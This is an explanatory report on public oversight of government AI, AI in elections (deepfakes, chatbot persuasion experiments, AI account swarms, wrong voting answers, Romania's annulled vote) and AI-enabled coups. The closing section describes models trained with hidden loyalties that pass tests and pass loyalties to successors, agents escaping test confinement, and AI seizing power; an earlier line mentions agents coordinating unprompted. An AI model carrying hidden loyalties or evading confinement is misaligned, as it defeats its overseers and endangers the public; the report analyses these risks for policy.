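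Other agencies complied by reclassifying their systems. The Energy Department decided that two of its systems were not high-impact, which released them from the requirements. Across the government, agencies have decided that 110 systems they had presumed to be high-impact are not, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Brookings also found 32 systems that had counted as risky under President Biden's rules and no longer did, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement. In August the government's personnel agency advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact either (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*).

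Some of these decisions are surely right. One of the Energy Department's two systems was an ordinary office assistant. But a score that an official reads before deciding may determine the outcome of most cases even if the agency does not call it the principal basis. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that it is much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision at all. The Dutch auditors had found the same incentive to classify systems as low risk, under different rules, so better wording would probably reduce the problem but not remove it. Someone other than the agency would have to check the classification.

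### Auditors and inspectors general

Auditors can monitor how government agencies use AI. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress, and most large agencies also have an inspector general, an internal watchdog who reports to both Congress and the agency's head. The Small Business Administration's inspector general wants the agency to classify high-impact AI uses better (Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). The agency had told the public it had no such uses. Another inspector general found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) kept inconsistent records of data checks on high-impact models (Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*).

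An audit's value depends on what the auditors examine. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office found in February that the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory contained the required information, but that the entries reveal little about how well the department's immigration enforcement tools perform. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) reports that the department's own inspector general looked at the substance and concluded that the department had not done enough to show that its systems met the rules.

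The Pentagon's AI is not in the public inventory, so audits are almost the only public source on it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit from October 2026, counts 378 uses. The office that oversees responsible use had filled three of its ten posts by February (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Four said that no requirement for it matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor its output (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026). Ten selected cases cannot give a rate for all 378, but they show that the written principles had not reached some of the people buying and running the systems.

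Auditors can only make recommendations, so GAO has asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier ones on AI. This suggests that asking the Pentagon had not been enough. Local governments have even less help with oversight. Dutch municipalities use much of the country's public-sector AI, but councillors doubt their own knowledge of it and only a few local audit bodies examine it, according to the *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024).

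### Legislatures and courts

Legislative committees can demand answers from ministers, which auditors usually cannot. The Dutch inquiry of 2020 brought down a government, and parliament has since pressed ministers to publish the algorithms that select people for checks. The senior minority members of two US House committees requested a closed-door briefing in October on the AI that informs military operations, covering record-keeping, vendor contracts and cybersecurity (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). The minority cannot issue a subpoena, so this kind of oversight is weakest when one party controls both the legislature and the government.

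Courts can stop a system, as the Federal Court in effect did with Robodebt. They can also force disclosure. According to Mackler, records that campaign groups obtained through lawsuits showed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. This had not come out in any audit. However, most lawsuits require a plaintiff who knows that a system has affected them, and a case may take years.

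### Explanation and appeal

The US immigration service uses a tool that flags asylum applications for extra scrutiny. Mackler found in its training materials that applicants do not learn when the tool has flagged them, and that officers need special authorisation to raise its findings in an interview. An applicant could therefore lose a case partly because of a software error and never have a chance to correct it.

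Under M-25-21, agencies must offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". None of the memo's seven practices requires agencies to tell people that AI was involved, so many will not know there is anything to appeal. Agencies also sometimes decide that no appeal is needed, as Homeland Security did when it marked the requirement "not applicable" for an airport screening tool. But Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that an error could stop somebody from travelling or lead to their detention. Article 86 of the AI Act is stronger on paper. It gives people a right to a clear explanation of the role AI played in a decision that significantly affects them, and it covers most kinds of high-risk AI.

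Human review works only if the reviewer has time and independent information. From 2019, ICE used an algorithm called Hurricane Score to rate, from one to five, how likely immigrants awaiting a decision were to abscond. The score was higher for people ICE was already monitoring closely, and a high score could justify still closer monitoring. A hurried officer who saw both the score and the monitoring level would think they confirmed each other. ICE has since retired the tool. At the Agriculture Department, an IT official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

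### What the registers leave out

The largest gap is the deliberate exclusion of military and national security uses. The US inventory excludes the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and any AI in a national security system. M-25-21 does not cover national security systems either, and its seven practices do not bind the intelligence agencies. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It generally requires police and border agencies to register their high-risk systems, but only the Commission and national supervisors can read those entries.

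American police agencies do publish inventory entries, with varying candour. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noticed that the Justice Department describes the output of one FBI tool only as "text". Early in the year, none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment, and the department acknowledged that its inventory was incomplete (MeriTalk).

Homeland Security's late-July update to its AI inventory shows that entries can become less informative over time. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the border agency downgraded an identity-checking tool without explanation and deleted its description of safeguards, although M-25-21 calls for a public summary of the reasons for such decisions. ICE moved its licence-plate reader back to "pilot" status, though the tool had been operating since September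 2025. Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration. ICE also disclosed that a translation tool used in immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, about a year before the inventory listed it as deployed. Revisions do not always reduce scrutiny, however, and the same update moved another screening tool into the high-impact category.

Agencies, by contrast, have hardly used formal waivers so far. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but has to justify the waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. FedScoop found one in use, for a document search tool at the Los Alamos laboratory. Agencies have little reason to seek a waiver when they can call a system a pilot or decide that it is not high-impact.

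Purchases create another gap in reporting. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to list AI that a contractor builds or buys for them, though they can report common office products collectively. It is less clear whether agencies must report AI when they buy only its results. ICE has hired 13 companies to find people's whereabouts with commercial data and AI-assisted research, and each may receive up to 50,000 cases a month, or 650,000 across all 13. An agency that receives only an address may not consider itself a user of AI. The Federation of American Scientists says agencies and vendors also struggle to tell when in a purchase to assess the risks. According to Brookings, the inventory also omits AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting programme.

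### Secrecy, paperwork and cleared overseers

Governments have reasonable grounds for withholding some details. UK government guidance mentions information that could endanger safety, harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or let people game a process. A benefits office that published the exact score that triggers a fraud check would help fraudsters stay just below it. But the office could disclose that the score exists, what data it uses in general terms and how often it wrongly flags people. OMB's rules similarly require agencies to publish whatever parts of an entry they can, and forbid them to withhold one to avoid embarrassment or conceal a violation of the law. Agencies withheld only 24 entries from the latest inventory, so the exclusion of whole departments matters far more than the withholding of individual entries.

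The complaint about paperwork is harder to dismiss, because staff who fill in forms are not improving services and the government has few specialists to spare. Brookings found only 160 advertisements since the start of 2025 for full-time federal jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Slow adoption also harms people, such as a veteran who waits longer for a doctor to review a scan. OMB has tried to limit the work by letting agencies report 20 routine uses, such as transcribing meetings, collectively, and by requiring the seven practices only for the riskiest systems, which number 445 out of more than 3,600. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology points out that agencies have been working on similar requirements since March 2024. An agency without the staff to test a system that affects people's liberty probably can't supervise it properly.

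For systems that must stay secret, the usual proposal is an overseer with a security clearance. Such overseers already exist, including inspectors general and the intelligence committees of Congress. GAO's Pentagon audit shows that outsiders can examine military AI and publish useful findings without revealing how a weapon works. Mackler wants independent audits of Homeland Security's systems because the department currently decides which are too sensitive to reveal. She also wants to suspend any system that lacks a completed, public privacy assessment, and argues that existing law already allows this.

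A classified register would give cleared overseers a starting point. Agencies would list every AI system, overseers would check the list against contracts and budgets, and the public would see only totals. OMB already has a similar rule for waivers. An agency that withholds a system from the public must still publish how many systems have waivers and how many requirements it has waived for each.

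An overseer can have security clearance and still lack independence. In 2021 a commission set up by Congress to study AI and national security recommended strengthening the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes and can see classified material. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum. Overseers of secret systems need protection from dismissal even more than ordinary auditors do, because journalists and courts are less likely to notice when their work stops.

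## Protecting elections and public debate

Auditors, courts and parliamentary inquiries can expose a government that misuses AI, but voters decide whether it stays in office. AI can interfere with that decision in four ways. People can use it to forge a recording of a candidate, persuade voters through a chatbot, or run a network of accounts that pose as independent citizens. A chatbot with no political purpose can also give a voter the wrong election deadline.

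Researchers have measured chatbot persuasion on tens of thousands of people, but only in experiments that paid them to take part. Forged recordings have turned up in many real elections, but nobody has reliably measured how many votes they changed.

### Forged audio and video

A deepfake is a recording made or altered with AI so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. In experiments, deepfakes deceive people about as well as cruder forgeries do. The political scientists Barari, Lucas and Munger showed Americans an invented scandal about a US senator as a video, an audio clip or a written report. The video convinced about four in ten viewers, no more than the other two versions did. In a 2020 study, Vaccari and Chadwick showed a deepfake of Barack Obama to about 2,000 people in Britain. It left more of them uncertain than deceived, and that uncertainty lowered their trust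 in news on social media.

Politicians can exploit doubt about what is real. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno found that a politician could win back some support by dismissing a true written report of a scandal as misinformation. This did not work when there was video of the scandal, though it may start to as people learn how easy video is to forge.

The best-known cases from real elections were audio only. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which the leader of the Progressive Slovakia party seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. The law restricted campaigning in those two days, which made the recording harder to respond to. His party lost by about five points, but nobody has shown that the recording caused the loss. In January 2024, automated phone calls imitating President Biden's voice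 told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary, which Biden won easily. US regulators fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of criminal charges.

AI did not play an outsized role in misinformation about the 2024 US election, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. People who wanted to mislead voters mostly used older methods, such as real pictures with false descriptions. Campaigns were also wary of a backlash if they used AI. That has changed, and some of the new ads are hard to classify as lies. One ad in the 2026 Texas Senate race used fake clips of the Democrat James Talarico reading aloud posts that he had actually written on X.

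### Persuasion by chatbot

Two large studies from December 2025 showed that chatbots can change political opinions in conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The model was instructed to argue for a fixed position on one of 707 issues. The effect is the difference in agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

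Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. Conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, one of the models, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average, which contradicts the common fear that AI will persuade people by tailoring arguments to their personalities. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked much better, raising the effect to 10.6 points.

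Hackenburg and colleagues also made chatbots more persuasive by training a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. A campaign or a foreign government could therefore build a persuasive chatbot on cheap hardware without any AI company seeing how it was used.

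More persuasive models were also less accurate. In fact-checks, 81% of all the models' claims were rated accurate, but about 30% of claims were inaccurate with the most persuasive combination of methods, which moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points. The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly, since instructing a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether talking with an AI model changes people's support for candidates, which is usually harder to shift than their opinions on an issue. Participants were randomly assigned to talk with a model that favoured one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. *AI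 Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that more than 2,000 people took part in the US experiment. About six minutes with the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris.

AI chatbots changed candidate preference more than Lin and colleagues would have expected from video advertising. In Canada and Poland, the effect reached about ten points among opposing voters. Roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the models sometimes got facts wrong, especially when supporting right-wing positions.

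#### Chatbots against champion debaters

These studies did not show whether a chatbot persuades better than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in text conversations on British policy issues. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a £1,000 prize. The AI was still more persuasive than the debaters, even after most of them had used a coaching tool to practise against it.

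| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it no longer outperformed the coached debaters. A platform could in principle achieve the same effect by slowing political chatbots, but a campaign running its own software would have no reason to comply.

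#### From a paid experiment to a campaign

An effect measured this way may be much smaller in a real campaign. Participants were paid to take part, whereas most voters can leave the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck, since long conversations full of information work best but are also the hardest to get people to have. Participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted (Nature Asia, 2025). They also heard one side for a few minutes without rebuttal, but in a campaign the other party would have a chatbot too.

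Suppose a party's chatbot raises support for its candidate by 4 points on a 100-point scale among the people who talk to it, 5% of voters talk to it, and a third of the effect remains on polling day. The average shift across the electorate is then less than 0.07 points, and it would be about 0.7 points even if half of all voters talked to the chatbot. A rise in support also doesn't necessarily change a vote, since a voter whose support for a candidate goes from 10 to 14 will still vote for somebody else.

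Research on older campaign methods also suggests caution. In 2018 the political scientists Kalla and Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in the United States. Their best estimate of the effect on voters' choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

The experiments should be taken seriously for two reasons. First, the chatbots also changed what people did with their own money. In the 2026 study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Second, a campaign may not need to attract anyone to a special chatbot, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose ones every week, sometimes about politics. A consistent slant in one of those would reach people who had started the conversation themselves. Auditing the training and instructions of popular assistants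 is therefore more important than auditing the bots that parties build.

### Networks of AI accounts

Governments and companies have long paid people to run false accounts on social media. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents could do this work with little supervision. The article, published in *Science* in January 2026, is a policy argument and reports no experiment.

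An AI swarm is a group of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities and memories. The accounts pursue a shared goal but vary their wording so that platforms cannot detect them by searching for copied text. They join existing communities, test which messages get a response and adapt. The main danger is a false consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to believe, so a thousand fake community members could shift opinion without making a persuasive argument. Swarms could also harass critics into silence, or fill the web with text that later AI models learn from.

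Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments in a Reddit debating forum. Some of the accounts claimed invented identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. The forum's users learned of the experiment only when the researchers told the moderators. After protests, the researchers did not publish their results. In the Hugging Face attack, which was unrelated, hundreds of agents coordinated through a message board without anyone telling them to.

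The influence operations that companies have exposed are simpler. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). People still directed this operation, and its success depended on editors not checking whether a contributor existed.

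Propaganda can also reach people without changing their minds. A 2023 study by Eady and colleagues found no measurable link between exposure to Russia's false Twitter accounts during the 2016 US election and changes in attitudes or voting. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and the accounts mostly reached people who already agreed with them. A swarm that joined communities of undecided people might change more minds, but nobody has shown this in an election.

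Evidence is mixed on how much propaganda websites pollute chatbots' answers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites 33% of the time. Later that year, academic researchers asked four chatbots a different set of questions and found a rate of 5%. They concluded that chatbots use such sites mainly when reputable ones have published nothing on the subject.

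### Wrong answers about voting

Chatbots can also mislead voters when nobody intends it. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), from the US nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, describes a test of seven AI products during the midterm campaign. A consultancy ran the test for the nonprofit, taking questions word for word from Google's most common search suggestions and asking them about 63 close races. It had collected 151,872 answers by late October.

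In an October sample, 13.9% of chatbot answers about how, when and where to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. In one example from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

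In the NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports that Anthropic objected that part of a nonprofit's test used its interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the ordinary website. NPR also tested five chatbots itself, and four of them listed candidates to vote for when pressed.

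*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that a separate study in September found nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. That is more than twice the other study's rate, but it includes answers that were only incomplete.

The chatbots refused or failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A refusal is safer than a wrong date only if it links to an election office that answers in the voter's language. Just 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish.

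No study has counted how many people failed to vote because of a chatbot. Many who got a wrong answer will have checked it elsewhere or heard the right date from a campaign. Wrong answers about voting are probably the easiest of the four problems to reduce. No opponent is trying to defeat the fix, the correct answers are public, and the large differences between products suggest that the weaker ones could improve quickly. A developer could have its chatbot quote the official page for the voter's state instead of answering from memory.

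### AI in the 2026 midterms

AI-made political advertising grew into a large business during the 2026 US midterm campaign. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or altered with AI by May. Its report *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) raised the count to 164 in early September, with just under $80 million spent on them. By mid-October the group had found 220 ads and $137 million in spending (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). Spending for the midterms totaled $187 million, and Republican-affiliated groups placed 90% of the ads (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

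The spending figures cover the money paid to show the ads, not what campaigns spent on AI. The October figures average more than $600,000 per ad, which suggests the count mainly captures professional advertising and misses free posts. The researchers looked for AI disclaimers, press reports and visible signs of AI, so they will also have missed ads that were good enough to pass as ordinary film. The comparable figure for 2024 was $50,000, though researchers may have overlooked more AI then.

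Only some of the ads were obvious fantasy. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) describes an ad showing a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton, and another showing the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Death to America". Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency with an interest in making American elections look chaotic, but the Wesleyan data support its general picture. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice that AI had made them.

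In a survey by the foundation of the political consultants' association, cited by Xinhua, 1% of respondents called AI their most credible source of election information, but one in five planned to use it to research a race. Twice as many had already received election details from an AI summary above their search results, whether or not they wanted one. Firms and advocacy groups on both sides now advise candidates on how to influence what chatbots say about them.

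Democrats won both houses of Congress although Republicans placed most of the AI ads. This is weak evidence about the ads' effect, because a president's party usually loses ground in midterms and Republicans might have done worse without the ads. But it does show that a large lead in AI advertising was not enough to outweigh the other factors in the election.

### Monitoring units and public warnings

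France has a permanent agency, Viginum, to detect foreign manipulation online. The government created it in 2021 under the prime minister's defence and security secretariat. Viginum examines publicly visible posts and websites for operations that meet four conditions: a foreign actor is involved, the content is misleading, it is spread deliberately and by artificial or automated means, and the operation threatens the nation's fundamental interests. When it finds one, it can publish the technical evidence. In February 2024, it exposed a network of 193 websites spreading pro-Russian material. NewsGuard later tested chatbots on the network's content.

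The agency can act only when a foreign actor is involved, which keeps it out of domestic politics and protects French citizens from a government that might label its critics as manipulators. However, a French party could run an identical network and fall outside the agency's remit. Swarms of AI agents would make foreign involvement harder to establish, since an agent's writing carries no trace of its operator's mother tongue or working hours.

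Canada has concentrated on who should warn the public during a campaign, when every minister is also a candidate or a candidate's ally. Under its Critical Election Incident Public Protocol, adopted in 2019, five senior civil servants decide: the head of the civil service, the prime minister's national security adviser, and the top officials for justice, public safety and foreign affairs. Security agencies brief them throughout the campaign. If the five agree that one incident, or several together, threatens Canada's ability to hold a free and fair election, they inform the prime minister, the party leaders and the election authority. A public statement then explains what is known and how voters can protect themselves.

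The panel has never made such an announcement. In 2021, false claims about a Conservative MP, Kenny Chiu, circulated on the Chinese messaging service WeChat before he lost his seat, but the panel judged that they did not meet the national threshold. A public inquiry later found that foreign interference had not changed which party won the 2019 and 2021 elections, though it might have affected a few individual seats. There is good reason for a high threshold, since announcing that a foreign state is helping a candidate will probably lose that candidate votes, which officials cannot restore if the intelligence turns out to be wrong.

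In the 2025 election, Canada added a way to tell voters about threats that fell below the panel's threshold for declaring the election in danger. Officials held weekly press briefings, and on 7 April, three weeks before polling day, they disclosed a WeChat operation about Prime Minister Mark Carney that they linked to the Chinese government. The operation had not met that threshold.

### Duties of platforms in the EU

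The EU's Digital Services Act requires any platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess how its service could harm elections and public debate, and to take reasonable measures against those risks. European Commission guidelines from 2024 suggest labelling AI-generated content, employing staff who know the country and its language, preparing for incidents and reviewing performance after the vote. The maximum fine for breaching the Act is 6% of worldwide turnover.

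The EU's Digital Services Act regulates a platform's systems more than individual posts, so the European Commission can examine whether false accounts can easily trick a recommendation algorithm without having to decide whether a particular claim about a candidate is true. The Act also gives researchers a right to some of the platforms' data, which outsiders need to detect networks of coordinated fake accounts. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to this data.

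The EU's Digital Services Act is of little use in protecting an election already under way, because a case takes months or years and a campaign lasts weeks. On 17 December 2024, the Commission opened a formal case over TikTok's handling of the Romanian election, more than three weeks after the first round. The Act can still improve a platform's precautions for the next election.

### Labels and provenance marks

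A label shows viewers that AI made a recording, while a provenance mark lets software check where the recording came from. Some marks are signed records attached to the file, which list the camera or program that produced it and any later edits. Others are invisible watermarks in the picture or sound. In June 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott shared a picture that seemed to show Talarico as a woman. PolitiFact reports that Google's Gemini identified most or all of the picture as made or edited by Google's AI. Gemini probably detected the watermark that Google puts in images its tools produce.

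This works only when the tool's maker cooperates. A screenshot removes the signed record, and someone using an open-weight model can switch the watermark off, so a missing mark does not prove that content was made without AI. Chatbots are not a reliable substitute. The Brennan Center, a US legal institute, found between February and August 2026 that most chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own (Ahmed).

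The absence of a label can also mislead. Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines carried a fact-checker's warning, readers became more inclined to believe those without one. If AI labels work the same way, labelling fewer than a third of AI campaign videos could make the rest look more authentic. Campaigns also have a reason to avoid labels, since researchers at New York University found that an AI disclaimer made viewers think worse of the candidate behind the ad. Provenance marks may be more useful for showing that a recording is genuine, because a newspaper or candidate has good reason to keep the signed record intact.

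### Deepfake laws and free speech

By June 2026 more than 30 US states had passed laws on AI-generated media in political advertising, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*. The most common type requires a clear label, and some states prohibit certain deepfakes outright.

Enforcement often comes too late to help voters. OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster, reported in July that state officials were investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood had broken a disclosure law with a series of AI videos. By then he had lost the Republican primary in which he used them. A fine may discourage future candidates, but it would not inform the people who watched the videos in May.

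The strictest laws against deceptive election content have done badly in court. California passed two in 2024. One required large platforms to block or label such content, and the other prohibited anyone from knowingly distributing it in the months around an election. Christopher Kohls sued after making a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad that imitated her voice, and a federal judge struck down both laws in August 2025. The platform law conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

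The judge held that the law on distribution violated the First Amendment. American courts allow the government to restrict political speech because of its content only if the restriction serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The judge accepted that California had a strong interest in honest elections, but found that the law covered far more than harmful lies and that countering false speech with more speech, the usual remedy, was less restrictive. The law allowed labeled parody, but the required label was so large that it would have filled Kohls's screen.

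Minnesota's ban fared better at first. In January 2025, a judge declined to suspend it because one challenger had waited too long and the other's parodies were not clearly covered. The decision did not settle whether the ban is constitutional.

Narrower laws are more likely to survive in court. In a 2018 case about clothing at polling stations, the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that a state may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A false election date is easy to disprove and contributes nothing to political debate. A law against such messages could cover the New Hampshire calls, or at least a version that gave a false date, but would not cover the Talarico ad. Other democracies allow broader restrictions. South Korea prohibits deepfakes in election campaigning for 90 days before a vote, whether or not they deceive anyone. This rule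 is simple to apply but also forbids harmless satire.

### Romania's annulled election

In 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled a presidential election between its two rounds. Călin Georgescu, a nationalist who had been polling in single figures and declared no campaign spending, had come first in the first round with 23% of the vote.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | Georgescu wins the first round; Elena Lasconi comes second |
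| 28 November | The court orders a recount |
| 2 December | The court confirms the result |
| 4 December | The president declassifies intelligence reports on the campaign |
| 6 December | The court annuls the whole election; voting abroad in the second round has already begun |
| 8 December | Planned date of the second round |

The declassified reports described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the first round, and about $381,000 in payments from one TikTok user to people promoting Georgescu. They also described cyberattacks on election systems and compared the methods with those of Russian operations elsewhere. The court ruled that undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of digital technology and artificial intelligence had distorted the election. But the reports dealt mainly with coordinated accounts and paid influencers, and gave the public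 little evidence of what AI had contributed.

The argument for acting was that a mistaken decision not to act would be hard to undo. If Georgescu had won the second round and taken office, he would have commanded the armed forces and had influence over the intelligence services investigating his campaign. The court had two days left, so waiting for a criminal investigation would have meant accepting the result.

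Critics of the annulment objected that the court had cancelled more than nine million votes on evidence that voters could not check. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, concluded in January 2025 that a court should annul an election only in exceptional circumstances, should establish that the violations could have changed the outcome, and should not rely solely on classified intelligence. By then the investigative site Snoop had reported that the National Liberal Party, part of the governing coalition, had paid for an influencer campaign that helped Georgescu. The party denied intending to promote him. If the report was right, part of what looked like a foreign operation had started in Romania. Prosecutors presented a fuller case for Russian involvement only in September 2025, nine months after the ruling.

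The vote count shows how hard it is to prove that interference changed the outcome. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-place candidate, so to show that manipulation put him in the second round, the court would have needed evidence that it won him roughly one in six of his votes. No study of online influence supports an effect of that size with confidence. But Lasconi took second place by fewer than 3,000 votes, so almost any interference could have changed who came second.

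Romania held the election again in May 2025. The authorities had barred Georgescu from standing, so the result could not show whether voters wanted him. George Simion, a nationalist who supported him, won 41% in the first round, far more than Georgescu had, but lost to Nicușor Dan in the second. That level of support suggests that the false accounts had mostly amplified a movement that already existed.

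The worst failure probably came before the court was involved. The accounts became active two weeks before the first round, and a public warning then would have required much less certainty than an annulment. Canada's briefing about WeChat is a reasonable model, because officials said what they had seen and who they thought was behind it, and left the judgment to voters. A mistaken warning can still harm a candidate, so officials should publish the evidence with it and let the candidate reply. TikTok could also have removed the false accounts without anyone measuring their effect on the vote. Annulment would then be reserved for cases such as altered counts or a margin so small that proven fraud could have decided the result, and a court that annulled an election would have to show voters its evidence.

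## Preventing the use of AI to seize or entrench power

An election or a court ruling removes a leader only if soldiers, police and officials act on it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could end a leader's dependence on these people.

No known coup has relied on AI in this way. The argument is a forecast, and parts of it depend on AI systems that do not exist yet. AI could help an elected government wear down its opponents sooner, because that requires little more than software that can read records in bulk.

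### The argument for AI-enabled coups

The argument has five steps:

1. Seizing power, or keeping it illegally, takes many people. A would-be dictator needs soldiers to occupy buildings, police to arrest opponents, and officials and workers to keep the country running.
2. Some of these people may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent troops into Moscow, but commanders would not storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days.
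3. AI could eventually do most of this work, including the fighting.
4. Whoever controls the AI could build it to obey, so replacing people would also remove their refusals.
5. A very small group, or even one person, could then do what used to take thousands, even in an established democracy.

Historical evidence supports the second step. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that nonviolent campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006 succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones. They suggest this is partly because soldiers are more willing to change sides when the crowd is unarmed.

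A plot that needs many people is also hard to keep secret. If each person who knows about it independently has a 5% chance of exposing it, a plot of 100 people would stay secret less than 1% of the time, while a plot of five would stay secret 77% of the time. Real plotters recruit people they trust, so their chances are better, but they would still gain a lot by giving most of the work to AI systems.

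The fourth step is the most doubtful. In 2026 several developers could not keep their own agents confined to a test. An article in Just Security argues that AI-enabled militaries would be harder to govern than well-trained human forces, because complex AI behaves unpredictably and attackers can hack it. An AI capable of overpowering an army might also keep the power for itself, a risk that gives a rational plotter reason to hesitate but also threatens everyone else.

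### Three routes

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe ways AI could make a coup easier. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could also train hidden loyalties into its models. These models would pass the customer's tests, be deployed in the army or the ministries, and later act for the person they were secretly trained to serve. If AI systems help to build their successors, a model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to them.

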